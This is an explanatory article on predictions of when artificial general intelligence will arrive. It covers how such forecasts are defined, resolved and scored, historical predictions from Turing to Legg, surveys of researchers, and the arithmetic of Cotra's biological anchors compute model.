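# Predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how they changed after 2022

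## What a prediction of AGI has to state before it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the field began in the 1950s, mostly in remarks too vague to check. In the past decade, and far more often after 2022, forecasters attached definitions, probabilities and mathematical models to their dates. Most of those dates then moved decades closer, then partly back in 2025. A forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive is usually called a timeline. Timelines come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, company leaders and small groups that model AI progress, and they often differ by decades. Some of that disagreement is about AI, but some arises only because the forecasters are predicting different events.

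The claim that machines as clever as people will exist "within a generation" is hard to check because it gives no exact date, no test of cleverness and no probability. If thirty years pass without such machines, the claimant can still reply that a generation lasts thirty-five years, or that he only meant machines that play chess. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools the estimates of volunteers, are more specific. In late October 2025, about 1,800 volunteers together gave a 50% chance that the "first general AI system" would be public by June 2033. Their question accompanies an easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which Anthony (2020) opened on the site in January 2020. Both questions come with written tests that the system has to pass and a procedure for deciding whether it has. Forecasters call these conditions resolution criteria, and a question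 "resolves" when someone applies them and declares the outcome.

To be checkable, a forecast must define an event, give a date and a probability, and name a person or body to decide whether the event happened. A question can meet all four requirements and still have little to do with AGI itself. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, predicted whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. The site easily resolved the question to "no", but people learned little about machine intelligence from the answer. The events people care about are harder to define.

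### Five targets

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about HLMI and about full automation of labour (FAOL), a second target from the 2016 survey that concerns occupations instead of tasks.

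Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder Metaculus question on a rival forecasting site, preserves one full version of that question's conditions. The newest of the five targets comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and is defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions.

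| Target | What has to be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, do not count. | Nobody |
| FAOL | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exclusion. | Nobody |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One unified system that (1) passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for passing as human in typed conversation; (2) scores 90% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to; (3) matches the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data; (4) learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the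 screen and explores all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play. | Metaculus, on a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One unified system that (1) passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; (2) assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions when fitted with a suitable robot body; (3) scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge; (4) solves 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection at the first attempt. | Whichever comes first: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he picks |
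| LEAP's AGI | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. | More than half of the LEAP panellists |

A "unified" system can't be a bundle of separate programs, one per test. In the harder question, for example, the system must be able to explain its reasoning for an exam answer or name the parts of the model car while building it.

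The right-hand column raises as many problems as the middle one. The two survey targets have no judge, and it is hard to see how they could have one, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. For the survey's narrower tasks, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year "if they chose to", so a task can become feasible without anybody building anything. This is acceptable in a survey meant to record opinion, but it leaves later readers with nothing to check.

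When someone has to judge whether AGI has arrived, forecasters are partly predicting that judgment. Metaculus accepts the word of developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. LEAP's panellists forecast what their own colleagues will agree to. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Rose Hadshar described with the Forecasting Research Institute, the question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. That question is easy to settle, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's own standards.

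Tight wording has drawbacks too. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a published track record, defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The system passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Because judges might still be able to identify the machine long after it had become enormously capable, the group told its members to read the definition "in spirit". This probably made the forecasts more meaningful, but it also made them harder to resolve, because two honest people can disagree about what the spirit of the definition requires. Even a careful organisation can be inconsistent about what it is forecasting. In a footnote to the post that sets out LEAP's definition, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the event as a commercial system outperforming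 "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the definition's 90th percentile, and leaves out the limit on cost.

### How far a definition can move a date

Within a single 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The two answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL respondents had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some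 may also have taken "occupation" to imply physical work or actual adoption.

The form of the question can change the forecast even when the definition stays fixed. Respondents who named the year in which HLMI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years gave answers that implied 34 years.

Even forecasters with a good record give very different probabilities depending on how AGI is defined. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave probabilities for two events by 2070. They gave 13% to AGI, which the organisers defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.8% to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds every earlier year's by more than 15%. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question in the tournament had given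 a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050. They thought this more likely than AGI by 2070, despite the earlier deadline, because it required a philosopher's judgement and not the replacement of human labour. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the later survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Metaculus users also forecast different dates for different definitions. On 31 October 2022, they gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 2028 and the general system by 2040, a gap of twelve years. Three years later, the two dates were October 2027 and June 2033, so the gap had shrunk by about half.

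It would be wrong to conclude that everyone would agree if only they shared a definition. The tournament also asked for the date of a system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many fields, solves the APPS problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge*. That is nearly the harder Metaculus question with a video game in place of the model car, which if anything should make it easier. The superforecasters' median was 2060, twenty years later than the date Metaculus users gave at the same time for the version with the car. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, come to a similar view: definitions explain part of the disagreement, and people with the same training and the same data still differ widely. (Language models drafted most of that review, under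 the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

Surveys can also use the same label for different things. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the surveys by Grace and her colleagues, HLMI covers every task and includes a condition on cost, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

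### Median, most likely year, and conditions

A full timeline gives a probability for each year, but most reports reduce it to one date. This is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The median can differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the total probability is only 35% by the end of 2027 and reaches 55% by the end of 2028.

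Daniel Kokotajlo led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. The team kept the scenario's date at 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance.

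Neither figure conveys the spread. When eight members of Samotsvety gave their timelines in January 2023, their average dates were 2026 for a 10% chance of AGI, 2041 for 50% and 2164 for 90%. The 50% date is 15 years after the 10% date and 123 years before the 90% date. Individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. The 2164 average excludes two members who never reached 90% because they thought a catastrophe might come first.

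Many forecasts also depend on a condition. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050. For a single forecaster with those numbers, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. LEAP's experts put the conditional 75% mark at 2065, and a straight line between the two points gives about 2057 for 62.5%. Quoting the forecast as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" therefore makes the date about seven years too early, though this is a rough estimate because medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly.

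Other conditions are about events in the world. Samotsvety's members thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Some forecasters assume that no company or government deliberately slows development. If one does, their forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. Conditions therefore need resolution criteria as much as the predicted event does. The HLMI respondents' answers assume no "major negative disruption" to science, but nobody has said how bad a disruption would have to be for those answers to no longer apply.

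### Scoring a forecast

Once an event has a date and a judge, a standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

$$(p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 20% to an event that happens pays (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 70% pays (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the same two people pay 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything always pays 0.25.

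When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, the penalty is 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, so her expected penalty rises to 0.30.

The formula needs the outcome, *o*, which no one yet knows for a forecast about 2040. A timeline that gives a probability for each year can be partly scored earlier. Samotsvety's average of 31% by 2030 will get a penalty of about 0.48 if AGI has arrived by then and 0.10 if it has not, though the forecast also has to state whether "by 2030" includes 2030. But the first AGI can arrive only once, so even these scores give very little evidence about each forecaster, and luck affects the scores a lot. Someone who gives 20% to an event that happens may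 have been right to do so, and checking this takes many such forecasts, about one in five of which should come true. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters' records are of limited help here. Samotsvety, for example, says its record comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months.

A forecast about 2050 cannot be checked soon, so forecasters also predict milestones that should come earlier. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

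Some milestones are harder to observe. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is closer to what matters than a test score, but companies are unlikely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called for clearer milestones after a public argument over whether an existing model already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Test scores settle such arguments faster, but tests can soon stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best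 systems reach the top of the scale.

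## 1950 to 2015: confident dates without definitions

One of the earliest forecasts was also one of the most precise. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in "about fifty years' time" an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The forecast included a date, a test and a pass mark (the 70%), but Turing didn't give a probability that it would come true.

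Turing's reasoning was partly about labour. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, a history on a teaching website, he considered having sixty people write the program by hand over fifty years, and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it as a shortcut. No program met his standard by 2000. Modern language models roughly meet it, about two decades late, although five minutes of conversation is a much lower bar than AGI.

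### The founders' guesses

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, was vaguer about what he was predicting. In their joint 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had "in a visible future", which is too vague to check. He also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and that was clearly wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

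Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* date it to 1965. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts and found the sentence in a 1960 paper. He doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving.

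This defence is only partly right. Comparative advantage is about who should do which job when machines are scarce, and people can have it even in tasks that machines do better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reads Simon's whole paper as an argument of this kind. So the context shows that Simon did not expect people to run out of work. But his sentence is still a claim about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980, and they could not do it.

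The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, and he changed his mind in public. Muehlhauser collected his dates:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He attached a condition, that it would happen within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978. He thought the hard part was a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one.
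- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined this as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The 1965 forecast has a definition, a deadline and a rough probability, which is more than many later forecasts have. The machine was not built by the deadline, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast that could have meant 51%. The 1970 range is harder to defend, because it ended in 2004 and nothing like an ultraintelligent machine existed or seemed close by then.

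In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He pointed to programs that already played games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary sentences. His wording was loose, but on any normal reading the forecast had failed by 2000.

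In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach described it hurrying from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation should not count as a failed forecast by Minsky, though people often use it as one.

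These men were also not typical, since optimists had more reason to publish a date. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

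### Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Simon, Good and Minsky relied mainly on their own sense of how fast the field was moving. That sense had proved poor by the early 1970s, and few researchers offered dates afterward. Muehlhauser reports that the main collection of predictions contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain.

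In its simplest form the calculation needs three numbers: the operations per second the brain is supposed to perform (*B*), the operations per second that a given sum of money buys today (*C*), and the doubling time of the second number (*d*). If today is year *t*₀, the machine matches the brain in the year

$$t = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{B}{C}$$

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second. He based this figure on a comparison between the retina and robot vision programs, which he scaled up to the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

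Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, did a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he assumed the brain was about 2,000 times as powerful as Moravec had estimated. That difference is eleven doublings, which would delay the date by about 16 years at eighteen months per doubling. Kurzweil nevertheless expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020, ten years before Moravec's date, because he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking.

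The deeper problem with these forecasts is that they infer intelligence from hardware. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Extrapolation works for grind, but it gives a date for AI only if the forecaster has shown that no new ideas are needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. For example, the hardware for Moravec's first deadline came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that performed 10 trillion operations per second for about $5 million, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

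Kurzweil at least named a specific event. His 1999 book predicted that machines would "routinely" pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he kept that date and predicted that the Singularity, his name for a far larger transformation of human life by technology, would come in 2045. Armstrong and Sotala cite the 2029 claim as an example of a prediction specific enough to check, though the result would still depend a good deal on the length of the test and the choice of judges. That deadline has not passed, but some of his intermediate forecasts have come due, and some were badly wrong. For example, he expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019.

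Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also based his forecast on the hardware trend. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. His forecast was not limited to AI, because enhanced people would also count. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) describes technology with which we "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect.

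Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, came closest to a modern timeline. In blog posts between 2009 and 2011, he gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028, a most likely year of 2025 and a long tail of later dates, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. AGI did not arrive by 2018, an outcome he had given a 90% chance. He has since repeated the 2028 date.

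### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Famous predictions are a poor guide to how people predict in general, because they are often the embarrassing ones. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search the literature systematically. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

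Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. If the predictor said only that some form of AI would exist by a certain date, he used that date. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end point, so another reader could have dated some predictions fifteen years earlier or later.

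Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each prediction placed AI. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). This gives some support to the popular joke that AI is always twenty years away, though most predictions fell outside that window. They also concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

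The second conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor had reached the date, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert intuition without further argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, and the journalist Darrach was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

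Armstrong counted again, sorting the predictors by occupation. Of the researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 54% had predicted that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, against 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but such predictions were most common among AGI researchers, either because they knew more or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

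The research group AI Impacts (2015), to which Grace belongs, cleaned the data further in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. The median year by which predictors thought AI more likely than not was 2037. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people with surprising views are more eager to announce them.

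Even the cleaned data are a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest. Both groups were spread over the years ahead in much the same way, so current forecasters seemed to be repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect in this comparison. A forecast made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures are bound to be mostly short forecasts, and their resemblance to the whole set proves little.

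Predictions made before and after 2000 look about equally distant in when they expected AGI, but all six from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. The probability of that by luck is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the founders were probably unusually optimistic.

People who keep saying "twenty-odd years" may be ignoring the evidence, but a sensible forecaster could also give that answer every time. Someone who believes that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes her mind, will always put the median about 23 years away.

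### Predicting rescue within one's own lifetime

A less flattering explanation is that forecasters want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and the two matched. Maes did not keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's own collection of predictions supported the law only weakly. In half of the cases the predictor expected the Singularity before dying, even assuming everyone would live to 100.

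Armstrong and Sotala tested the more specific claim that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait, whereas older predictors would have given much shorter waits than younger ones if the claim were true.

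This is good evidence against the sharper version of the law for human-level AI. It is weaker evidence against Kelly's looser version, because a forty-year-old who names almost any date in the next few decades fits it, whatever her motives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also leaves open that the effect is real for mind uploading, the technology Maes asked about, since uploading might save the predictor's life and human-level AI by itself would not.

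### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses whom to ask. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the most cited survey from before 2016, sending a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. Later surveys by Grace and colleagues use the same term but set a higher bar of "every task".

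| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
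| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians that Müller and Bostrom calculated without the respondents who ticked "never". This affected the 90% date most, because 16.5% ticked "never" there. Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall 50% date of 2040, since they supplied 42% of the replies and gave the earliest date. The most cited authors, who probably best represent the whole field, said 2050. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should have defined "most professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

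The low response rate is a more serious weakness, because people who think the question silly are less likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email to see whether their views differed. Three replied, and their answers gave no sign that the others expected later dates, but three replies are too few to be sure.

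An earlier poll shows how much answers can depend on the audience and the question. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reported that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

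## 2016 to mid-2022: the first numerical models of arrival dates

Moravec and Kurzweil had put dates on the hardware for a human-level machine but not on the learning it would need. By 2020 researchers were building their most capable systems by training neural networks, and they could count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on that count in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how many operations it would take to train a sufficiently capable model and when somebody could afford them.

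"TAI" stands for transformative AI. Cotra's target was a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies of it were running. She had in mind economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. Because this definition is based on effects, her dates are not directly comparable with survey answers about machines that can do every task. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she treated the affordability of training compute as a proxy for TAI's arrival rather than forecasting it directly.

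### How much computation training might take

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for natural processes that had produced human intelligence and whose computation she could estimate. She chose six "anchors", gave each a wide range of possible computing requirements, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be roughly right.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
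|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network on the scale of the brain, with useful feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as that network but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million), and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
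| Medium horizon | A neural network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A neural network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more than any anchor implies.

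The lifetime and evolution figures come from multiplication. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because neural networks needed far more practice than people. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft*, had trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures like nematode worms were alive at any moment, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds.

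The other four anchors use a formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and *KP*^α is the number of data points needed to set them. *H* is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

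For the long-horizon anchor, for example, Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, and *P* at 3 × 10¹⁴. With *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, values from one of her examples, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each takes a subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. This is close to her median of 10³⁸, which she calculated from probability distributions.

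Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and standard training methods produced much less efficient learners. Natural selection had presumably shaped human learning over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to learn well might need equally slow feedback. There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons. For example, people can reward a promising step before its consequences are known, and they can split a long chain of reasoning into short steps. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training computation.

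She also used the fact that transformative AI did not yet exist as evidence about how much training compute it would require. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If ten or a hundred times as much compute were enough for a transformative model, she argued, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

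A similar argument counted against the genome anchor. If that anchor were right, it would cost only a little over $2 million to train a model that learned unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does, yet nobody had produced one. Under the assumptions behind the neural-network anchors, training would cost about $200 million, so the lack of such a model was unsurprising.

### From a requirement to a date

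The second half of the calculation concerns what a developer could afford. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) summarises Cotra's three trends for the years after 2025:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off once it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms halve the number of operations needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
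- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Together these determine how fast affordable effective compute grows, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If that growth were constant, a simple formula like the one behind Moravec's dates would give the year:

$$t = 2020 + \frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10} C}{\log_{10} g}$$

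*R* is the requirement, *C* is the compute of the largest training run of 2020, and *g* is the yearly growth factor. If the algorithmic halving time is 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range, the three trends contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 doublings a year. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, so *g* is about 2.5, which is 0.39 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The largest runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes a little over 29 years, which gives a date of 2049.

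The simple formula's date is very close to Cotra's own median, but partly by luck, because the formula leaves out two of her assumptions that have opposite effects. She expected spending to rise quickly before 2025, which brings the date forward, and she set limits on prices and spending, which push it back. The limits matter most for the expensive anchors, so the formula's dates for those are probably too early.

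In the formula, both the requirement and the speed of algorithmic progress have a large effect on the date. The short-horizon requirement of 10³¹ gives 2040 and the long-horizon requirement of 10³⁸ gives 2058, so multiplying the requirement by ten million delays the date by 18 years. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third of its previous value every year, and everything else in the medium-horizon case stays the same, the date moves 14 years earlier, from 2049 to 2035.

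To get a probability for each year, Cotra combined the anchors:

$$P(\text{affordable by year } t) = \sum_i w_i \, P(R_i \le C_t)$$

Here *w*ᵢ is an anchor's weight, *R*ᵢ its uncertain requirement, and *C*ₜ the effective compute that a developer could afford in year *t*. If each requirement were fixed at its median, the simple formula would give a probability of 5% in 2033, when the lifetime anchor became affordable. The probability would rise to 25% in 2040 with the short-horizon anchor, 35% in 2047 with the genome anchor, and 65% in 2049 with the medium-horizon anchor.

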